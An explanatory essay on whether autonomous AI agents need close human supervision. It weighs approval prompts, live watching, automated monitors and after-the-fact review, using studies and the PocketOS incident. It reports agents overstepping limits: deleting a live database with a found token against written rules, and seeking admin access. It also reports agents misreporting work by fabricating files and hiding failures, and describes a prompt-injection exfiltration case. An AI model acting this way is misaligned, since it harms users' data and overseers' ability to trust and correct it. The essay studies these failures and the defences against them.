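# Human Supervision and Monitoring of Autonomous AI Agents

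## AI agents and the ways people can oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. People use agents most often for software work, but also to analyse data, answer customers and draft documents. A user typically describes a task in a sentence or two, and the agent may then take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Does a person have to follow those steps as they happen to oversee the agent, or are records, software checks and the ability to intervene enough?

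### One task from start to finish

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, consists of a language model and a layer of software that gives the model tools to read files, run commands and search the web. Anthropic's developer documentation describes a short session in which a user tells the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. A test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. The model first requests a test run, and the software runs the tests and returns the result, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of the file and its test file, edits the code, and has the tests run again. After all three pass, the model writes a one-sentence report to the user and the run ends.

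An action, which developers also call a tool call, is one step by which an agent affects something outside itself. Reading a file also counts, although it changes nothing. The session above has five actions: two test runs, two reads and an edit. A person or a rule can block an action, but that stops only the one step. The model receives a rejection message and usually tries another way to reach the goal or reports that it could not continue.

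On larger tasks, the agent usually breaks the work into steps first. Claude Code has a setting that normally blocks all edits until the user has approved a written plan. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. This helps a reader follow what the agent is doing, though it does not always reflect what drove the choice. The transcript is the record of an agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results in one run. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result to a file on the user's computer.

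### How long agents work alone

A chatbot's text has no effect until a person does something with it, but an agent can act by itself, so a person may first learn of a mistake after it has taken effect. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. Users' messages triggered only 13% of the calls to the underlying model, and the other 87% followed automatically from the agent's previous step.

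Most of these stretches of work are short. A turn, meaning one user message and everything the agent does before it stops, had a median length of 63 seconds. A small number of very long turns raised the mean to about six and a half minutes, which is longer than nine in ten turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Code. The median turn took about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

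Some heavy users run several agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which required several agents working at the same time. Nearly 29% of employees had five or more running at once at some point in the week. OpenAI's staff are not typical, and about two thirds of outside users never ran two at the same time. But someone running five agents cannot watch each one closely, even if the individual turns are short.

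The tasks given to agents have also grown. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, about a quarter of individual Codex users in its sample had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Agents often finish such jobs much faster, but some runs are long. In one experiment in OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, the agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and produced some 30,000 lines of code.

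These figures show how long an agent kept working without a new instruction, and so how long its user could have been away, but not whether anyone was watching.

### Oversight, close supervision and monitoring

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines it similarly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Close supervision is a narrower form of oversight in which a person approves or watches each action as it happens. Monitoring means collecting and examining information about what agents do. People or software can examine this information during or after the run.

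Close supervision and monitoring can overlap, since a person who watches every action is also gathering information. Unlike close supervision, however, monitoring does not require someone's attention at every step. A company that stores all its agents' transcripts and has software scan them overnight is monitoring its agents without closely supervising any of them. Monitoring alone does not stop anything, so a person or program must be able to act on the findings by blocking a command, halting the run or repairing the damage.

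People often conflate supervision and monitoring when they argue about agents. A good reason for wanting to know what agents did justifies monitoring them, but it takes a further argument to show that a person must watch or approve each action as it happens.

### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

A person in the loop approves or refuses each action before the agent takes it. The software pauses and shows an approval prompt for that action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode does this before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The auth.ts task would therefore trigger three prompts, one for each test run and one for the edit. A person on the loop lets the agent proceed, watches its actions as they appear, and can interrupt. In Claude Code, a single key cancels the current action. A person reviewing afterwards looks at the finished changes,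 the report or the transcript.

The agent could go wrong on the auth.ts task by rewriting the tests so that they pass while the fault in the code remains, or by running a command that deletes customer records from a live database.

| Where the person stands | The agent rewrites the tests | The agent deletes live records |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Sees the proposed edit and can refuse it | Sees the command first and can refuse it, so the records survive |
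| On the loop | Sees the edit as it happens, can interrupt and undo it | Sees the command as it runs, perhaps too late to save the records |
| Reviewing afterwards | Finds the edit among the changes and restores the old tests | Learns of the loss from the transcript and needs a backup to repair it |

The difference between the columns comes from reversibility. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edit, but it cannot do this for databases or other remote systems. Reviewing a reversible action afterwards therefore loses little, and it lets the reviewer see the whole change and its outcome, an advantage the table leaves out. For example, an edit to a test can look sensible in an approval prompt, but a reviewer who sees the whole change can notice that the code being tested was never fixed.

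The table also assumes an attentive person who understands what is on the screen, which is a lot to assume. Someone following an agent live has to take in its chain of thought, tool choices, tool inputs and changes of plan, which Mitchell and colleagues note often arrive faster than people can meaningfully review them. People who face repeated prompts also develop approval fatigue and stop reading closely what they approve.

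In practice, users tend to move from approving actions to watching the agent work. Newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by a user's 750th session the share is above 40%. Interruptions also rise, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring, which is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Claude Code required approvals by default at the time, which pushed beginners towards them. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction. People were clearly steering the work, but we can't tell from interruption rates whether they were also catching dangerous actions.

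### Three purposes of oversight

People want oversight for different reasons. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues note in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that a person in the loop may be there to take on liability or to preserve human dignity, as well as to make the system more reliable. It helps to treat preventing harm, assigning responsibility, and keeping decisions in human hands as separate purposes, because an oversight arrangement can serve one well and fail another.

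If the aim is to prevent harm, oversight only has to stop or reverse a bad action in time, and a person need not be involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. A user had asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. A second AI model, which checks actions before they run, blocked the attempt without a human judging it.

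Responsibility also requires that people can establish afterwards who built, configured, instructed and approved the agent. In a white paper, Shavit and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented case. A user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, but the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer, who builds the model, could have made it more reliable. The deployer, who builds the model into a product and runs it, could have required approval for purchases. The user could have barred the agent from making purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues recommend that for each uncompensated direct harm, at least one person or organisation should be accountable.

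An approval prompt makes it easy to assign responsibility for an action because it records who approved it, but it may not make anybody safer. If a user approves a harmful command without understanding it, the harm still happens and the user is blamed, possibly for an outcome they could not reasonably have prevented. A complete transcript that someone reads a week later also prevents no harm, but it may be exactly the evidence a court or an insurer needs.

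Human control over a decision matters when people think a human should make it, even if a machine would choose equally well. Mitchell and colleagues trace part of the human-in-the-loop idea to demands, in the debate over autonomous weapons, that a person authorise consequential actions. Shavit and colleagues raise an everyday case, asking whether an agent should ever enter into a legal contract without its user's approval.

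This purpose does not require people to approve every step. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) examined roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, as classified by a model that read the transcripts. Each user message led to around ten actions on average. A user who settles the plan and then lets the agent work unattended may keep more of the important decisions than one who approves every command in a plan the agent chose.

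### The 2023 white paper and what has changed since

The white paper was an early attempt to say who should do what to keep agents safe. Its authors treated being an agent as a matter of degree. On their definition, a system counts as more of an agent the harder the goals it can reach, the more complicated the settings it can handle and the better it adapts to surprises, all with "limited direct supervision". This describes what a system is able to do with little supervision and leaves open how much it should get. But the benefits that the authors expected, such as saving users' time and letting one person get far more done, depend largely on not supervising every step. They proposed seven practices:

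1. Test whether the agent can do the intended task reliably.
2. Limit what the agent may do, and require a person's approval for some actions, such as a large and irreversible payment.
3. Give the agent cautious defaults, for instance that users would rather not spend money.
4. Show users the agent's reasoning and a ledger of its actions.
5. Have a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions automatically.
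6. Make it possible to trace an agent to the person behind it, perhaps through a unique identifier.
7. Make sure that the user can always shut the agent down, along with any further agents that it has started.

Approval covers only some actions on this list. For the rest, the authors preferred the ledger, which lets users see more without slowing the agent much, provided that actions reviewed only afterward were easier to reverse. They already worried that people who had to approve many decisions quickly would stop considering each one. They also called the ultimate value of automatic monitoring uncertain.

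At the time, this was mostly a future problem. According to the paper, systems like GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. Agents now work for hours at a stretch, and software has begun to approve their actions in place of users. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In late October it began extending the change to most of its Claude apps. OpenAI has not gone as far. According to its documentation from spring 2026, Codex still sent approval prompts to the user by default, with a reviewing agent as an option. OpenAI says this agent weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.

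The debate over close supervision has sharpened as a result. In February 2026 Anthropic, which sells agents and so has an obvious interest in the matter, opposed requiring people to approve every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, agree that the usual approval prompts work badly, but they want developers to redesign agents around what a human overseer needs, including deliberate points of friction. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

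## The argument that agents acting alone need close human supervision

The argument for having a person follow everything an agent does has five premises:

1. Agents can take actions that do serious, lasting harm.
2. Testing before release cannot rule such actions out.
3. People cannot yet rely on agents to avoid these actions or to report them.
4. Something outside the agent must therefore notice a harmful action in time and be able to stop it.
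5. That something must be a person who attends to each action.

If all five hold, agents should run only under close supervision.

The first four premises leave open who or what does the noticing. It could be a person at the screen, a program that checks each command, or a reviewer who reads the transcript before a delayed payment goes out. Someone can accept all four and conclude that agents need monitoring and a working way to stop them, but still let them run without a person watching most of the time. The argument needs premise 5 to get from monitoring to close supervision, and that premise is the hardest of the five to defend.

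### Lasting harm and the limits of testing

Much of the support for premise 1 comes from what agents can access. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that an agent with access to a bank account can empty it, and that steps which look safe individually can combine to cause harm. An agent that works through ordinary screens with a user's stored credentials can also delete files or spend money without setting off an alarm, because its activity looks like the user's own. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work, leaving the show unable to air.

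Premise 1 requires only that agents occasionally take an action that nobody can reverse, and an agent may not recognise such an action when it comes to it. The objection that most of what agents do is minor and easy to undo therefore does not refute the premise. It is a much stronger objection to having a person watch every step. A coding agent spends much of its time reading files and running tests, so a person who watched all of it would mostly see steps that could not hurt anyone.

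The main support for premise 2 is that developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) argue this, and note that testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers. An experiment with a vending machine illustrates that good results in one place may not carry over to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small machine in its own office, at a loss. Months later, with improved models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", the business did much better there. The same system then went to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

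Employers can supervise new staff less closely than AI agents, though no test rules out harm by either, because they have other ways of keeping staff in line. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on the law and economics of agency, which deal with people who act on someone else's behalf. Bonuses, penalties and the threat of liability give a human agent reasons to behave well when nobody is looking, and so replace some supervision. An AI agent has no salary to lose. A developer could try to build in some financial self-interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control.

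This is a good reply, though it covers only part of what employers do. They also restrict new staff's access and audit their work afterwards, and both methods apply to software too.

### Whether agents can be left to police themselves

Mitchell and colleagues' 2026 paper collects evidence that agents neither reliably avoid harmful actions nor reliably admit to them, so someone else has to notice. Researchers have found agents that concealed a failure by presenting unsupported results, substituting a different source for one they could not open, or fabricating files. Agents also sometimes invent tools that do not exist or misstate what a real tool returned, and one study the paper cites found that work on improving models' reasoning made this problem worse. An agent's own summary of its work is useful, but it is poor evidence of whether the agent did something wrong.

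Many people in the field hope that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, will eventually remove the need for close supervision. If it succeeds, premise 3 becomes false and the argument fails. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet demonstrated alignment good enough to make oversight unnecessary. They also think some failure is unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve users who want conflicting things.

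Their more interesting worry is that training could make overseers less careful. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent, confident answers even when those answers make them less careful. If a tired overseer approves plans quickly and the developer treats each approval as a sign of success, training could favour plans that are easy to skim and approve, which would make the next overseer even less careful. This is plausible, but it is a prediction based on studies of chatbots and automation, and nobody has yet shown the whole loop in a deployed agent.

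Kolt observes that problems with AI agents often come from a lack of competence, whereas problems with human agents more often come from motivation. An AI agent can pursue exactly the goal its user set and still delete the wrong database, a mistake that alignment in the sense of good aims would not prevent.

Premise 3 includes the word "yet" because agents may become reliable enough to make it false, perhaps for some kinds of work well before others. Showing that this had happened would require records of what agents did in real use, including when they believed nobody was checking. So even someone optimistic about alignment has a reason to monitor agents in the meantime.

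### Noticing in time

The best objection to premise 4 is that restricting an agent can make harm impossible, so nobody has to notice anything to prevent it. A sandbox keeps an agent's commands from affecting anything outside a closed environment, and narrow permissions have a similar effect inside a larger system. For example, an agent without credentials for the live database cannot delete it, even if nobody is watching. Engineers at Anthropic call this capping the "blast radius", the most damage an agent could do. They treat it as one way to make a capable agent safe enough to deploy, and supervision by a human in the loop as another.

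Limits like these should probably come first, since they work at any speed and don't depend on a person staying alert. But they also make an agent less useful. An agent that books travel, for example, has to be able to spend money. Setting the right limits also gets harder as the agent can do more. Mitchell and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that developers of simpler agents control which code can run, whereas an agent that writes and runs new code can open breaches that its developers did not foresee. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the potential damage from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, too great to release it. Premise 4 therefore still holds, but only for the harmful actions that remain possible for the agent.

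How quickly someone has to notice an agent's mistake depends on the system the agent is acting on. A person who checks every morning can stop a mistaken deletion that takes effect after two days, but if it takes effect at once, even a minute later is too late.

Stopping an agent is a separate problem. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, an automatic kill-switch works only if someone can specify in advance the events that should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent in unfamiliar situations. Rolling back an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there is none once a payment or a message has gone out. Someone who accepts premises 1 to 4 should therefore want good records, checks that run while the agent is working, and systems that leave time to act on what those checks find. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use reaches a similar main conclusion, that effective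 oversight will need new ways of monitoring agents after deployment.

### Why a person, and why every action

The strongest support for premise 5 again comes from the 2026 paper by Mitchell and colleagues. They argue that reviewing only the finished output misses errors and that testing beforehand cannot cover everything, so someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running. They conclude that human supervision should be more deeply integrated into how agents work.

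The group's 2025 paper cites a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. The case strongly supports keeping a person between a computer's output and a catastrophic act. But the people who prevented disaster intervened at one critical point, with independent information and some time to use it, and nobody was approving the computers' individual steps.

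Software could do this monitoring instead of a person. A program can read every command as fast as the agent issues it, and Claude Code's auto mode already uses a second model this way. Kolt considers such monitors promising but potentially dangerous, because an AI monitor can fail in the same ways as the agent it checks. The vending machine's AI "CEO", for example, did not prevent the PlayStation from being given away. A monitor's failure could also do wider damage if people trust agents more because a monitor is present.

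That reply shows that software will miss things. Premise 5 also requires showing that a person attending to every action would miss fewer, and there are reasons to doubt this even before looking at how reviewers perform in tests. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something circular in asking humans to monitor systems that developers built to outperform humans.

Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Some of their newer evidence is weak. For instance, they cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which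 is a different task from supervising a coding agent. The older work on automation supports their argument better, and it is consistent with the approval fatigue that users of agents report.

The same authors therefore give both the best argument for real-time human supervision and one of the best reasons to think it will fail. Some of the design changes they propose to prevent that failure would slow reviewers down, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Others would reduce how often people have to review the agent's work. An agent might finish a logical unit of work and then present it all for review, or the developer might decide in advance which actions need approval, so that people save their attention for the decisions that need it.

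These proposals keep people involved during the run without having a person attend to each action. They suggest a weaker version of premise 5, that a person must decide on some actions. This version is much easier to defend, and it leads to approval at chosen points instead of close supervision throughout.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch.

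The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, not knowing that it also allowed the deletion of live data. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups stored in the same volume.

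The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the lost data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*. The disruption was serious, but because the loss was not permanent, the case supports premise 1 less strongly than Crane's first account suggested.

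The incident supports premises 2 and 3 better. By Crane's account, Railway's chief executive said the deletion should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how AI systems behave. The agent also had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had gone ahead, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

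Crane calls this a confession, which gives it too much weight. A model's later answer to an accusing question may not describe what led to the action. The reply is better evidence that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not prevent the action.

Which arrangement would have?

| Arrangement | Would it have prevented the loss? |
|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Probably, if the person read the command and asked why the task needed a deletion |
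| A person watches the agent live | Almost certainly not, as the whole thing took nine seconds |
| A person reads the transcript afterwards | No, although it would help explain the loss |
| Software checks each command before it runs | Probably, if it blocked deletions that the user had not requested |
| The token works only for web domains | Yes, as long as the agent found no other token |
| Deletions take effect after 48 hours | Yes, because Crane learned of the problem the same day |

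Crane's account in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article in IBM's magazine, is direct evidence about watching an agent live. He said the deletion happened as he watched from his computer, and that he began to understand what had happened when he got texts saying systems were going down.

Approving each action would have given him a real chance to stop the deletion, which is the strongest support the case offers for premise 5. But the approval prompt would have shown only a command containing the token, the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier made of letters and numbers. Nothing in it showed that the volume held live data, and Aquino reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production. An alert reviewer would have refused because nobody had asked for a deletion, but one who had already approved dozens of harmless commands that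 afternoon could easily have assumed, as the agent did, that this one affected only staging.

Narrower permissions would have worked even if nobody was alert at the time, but somebody had to set them up correctly beforehand. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited this way. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Either way, Crane did not know what the token could do, and permissions offer little protection when their owner misunderstands them.

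The 48-hour delay looks like the most dependable remedy, because it would have worked even if everyone had made the same mistakes. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard, but not those made through the older route that the agent used. It has since extended the delay to that route and to the backups. Someone must still notice the deletion before the delay ends, so the remedy fits premise 4 well, but nobody has to be watching when the deletion happens.

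Crane wanted destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete on its own, such as a reply to a text message, but he did not ask for a person to approve everything an agent does. He also wanted limited tokens, backups stored elsewhere and published commitments on recovery. He thought the protection has to be built into the systems that carry out the commands, because instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

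### Where the main participants stand

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) propose something more limited than the close supervision their paper's title suggests. They describe five levels of agent, from a program in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next to one in which the model creates and runs new code. They oppose building the top level, which they call fully autonomous, and prefer systems that leave people some control. To keep that control, they ask for reliable ways to override an agent, clear boundaries on its operation, and methods for verifying that it stays within them.

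How much this would forbid depends on how one reads the definition. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so the description of the top level seems to cover products that millions of people use. But elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a sandbox. Under that definition, leaving such an agent alone for hours is compatible with the paper.

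The paper also gives stronger evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how much it rises. It uses claims about agents from product descriptions, surveys and news reports to judge how fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as autonomy increases. It does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. The paper accepts that more autonomous agents may be more helpful and efficient, but sees no clear benefit in going from high autonomy to full autonomy.

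Kolt agrees with much of this diagnosis but does not expect human oversight alone to solve the problem, partly because an agent's results may be hard to judge even afterwards. For example, an agent running an online shop might make hundreds of pricing decisions, with no obvious standard for which were sensible. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents more visible to outsiders and settles who is liable for them.

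Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, are also sceptical of adding more supervision. They argue that the placement of checkpoints is what matters. People should step in when uncertainty is high, when an action affects someone other than the user, or before an action that is consequential and hard to reverse, since confirming a payment is no use after it has gone through.

They also looked for such arrangements in 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed records that could be used to monitor an agent. Only 6 made clear where the checkpoints were, 2 explained how to recover from a bad action, and 1 gave affected people a way to challenge it. The researchers chose documents with plenty of technical detail and could not see companies' private controls, so these counts do not measure how often such controls exist. But they do suggest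 that people who write about agents give much more thought to recording actions than to stopping or repairing them.

Agent developers tend to favour letting users step in when they want to. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* recommends approving a plan at the start instead of each action. A user can still interrupt the agent at any point, or require approval for particular actions, such as sending a calendar invitation. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

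This is a reasonable way to keep control of what an agent is trying to do, but the PocketOS case shows its weakness. A plan would not have included the deletion, because the agent improvised it after hitting an obstacle. The right to interrupt at any point helps little when a command finishes in seconds. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) add that even experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

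Plans and interruptions therefore need to be backed by a safeguard against fast, destructive steps that nobody expected. Railway, which sells hosting to people who use agents, now aims to "make the destructive thing slow" and recovery fast. That would cover deletions on Railway's own platform, but an agent working across many services would need similar protection on each.

### Responsibility and the moral crumple zone

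Some people want a person to make consequential decisions so that someone is accountable for them. Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, as saying that "the only accountable entity is the human being". A program cannot be punished or made to pay damages. Supporters of this view argue that if a person must answer for each consequential action, a person should decide on it. Their argument would apply even if software caught every mistake.

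The law of agency gives the idea some support. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a 2025 paper, notes that those who act through agents must take reasonable care to train and supervise them, and can be liable if they fail to do so and others are harmed. But an employer can take reasonable care without watching each employee constantly.

The main objection comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and its builders. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both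 put much of the blame on the operators and too little on the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

Close supervision of agents could easily produce the same result. Suppose Cursor had shown Crane the deletion command and he had clicked to approve it. The token would have been just as powerful and the backups would still have been in the wrong place, but Crane would be on record as having authorised the deletion. Cursor and Railway could then have defended themselves much more easily without having made their products any safer.

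A defender of human decisions can accept this and still insist that people remain responsible. Since the objection is to responsibility without control, one answer is to give supervisors enough control to justify holding them responsible. They would need time to think, information that makes the likely consequences clear, and authority to refuse without being penalised for slowing the work down. Supervisors could have all of this for a handful of important decisions, but very few could have it for every action of an agent that takes dozens of steps in a few minutes.

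People can also be responsible for choices they made before the agent acted. In the PocketOS case, they had far more than nine seconds to think about these choices, which included Crane's decision to keep a token in a file the agent could read, Railway's decision to let one command delete a volume immediately, and whatever Cursor did or failed to do to enforce its rules against destructive commands.

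## Human review: what people catch and how much they can check

A person who approves an agent's actions can prevent harm only by refusing the harmful ones. How well a reviewer does this is measured by the detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions they catch, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions they wrongly flag. In 2026, several research groups tested people supervising AI agents. The results varied widely, but in every experiment people missed a substantial share of what they should have caught.

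### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. The experiment compared people with the automated monitor that reviews actions in that mode.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

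The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that it had allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

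Together, the person and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) if an objection from either were enough to stop a command. The monitor alone would have stopped 89.0%. Adding the person therefore raises the share stopped by about half a percentage point, but requires an approval prompt for every action.

Human review, often defended as a backup to software, is useful only if it catches what the software misses. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have refused about 16. Some of the commands were presumably hard for both to recognise.

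Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

With this many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The study's design raises bigger doubts. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval had no consequences for them, and a developer protecting a live customer database would probably read more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

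The dangerous commands may also have been easier for the monitor to catch, because it compares each action with what the user asked for, and a command swapped in from outside has no connection to the task. Agents' real mistakes tend to look more like reasonable attempts to finish the job. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the monitor missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions. In the same post, Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

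So 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a careful developer would catch. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still miss nearly half of them.

### What users approve in practice

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything.

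Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, and few care how an agent searches a folder. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if users read every prompt carefully.

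Users' settings are better evidence that many users do not want to review commands one by one. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so the user's skill at reviewing commands made no difference in those sessions.

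*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt had shown a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

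Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database counted as a 7. Harmful actions at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

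Users were not randomly assigned to manual or auto mode, which weakens the comparison considerably. Users who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves bring their riskiest work into manual sessions, so those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the reviewers were excellent. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If those systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode figure would fall even if the mode were no safer. The result fits the experiment, but on its own it would not show that manual approval is worse.

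### Independent experiments on approval

Two experiments by researchers outside Anthropic found higher detection rates. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that can look harmless when they reach the reviewer. In one example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

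Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different amount of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
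| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect put in one statement | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from putting the combined effect in one statement could easily be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without the statement.

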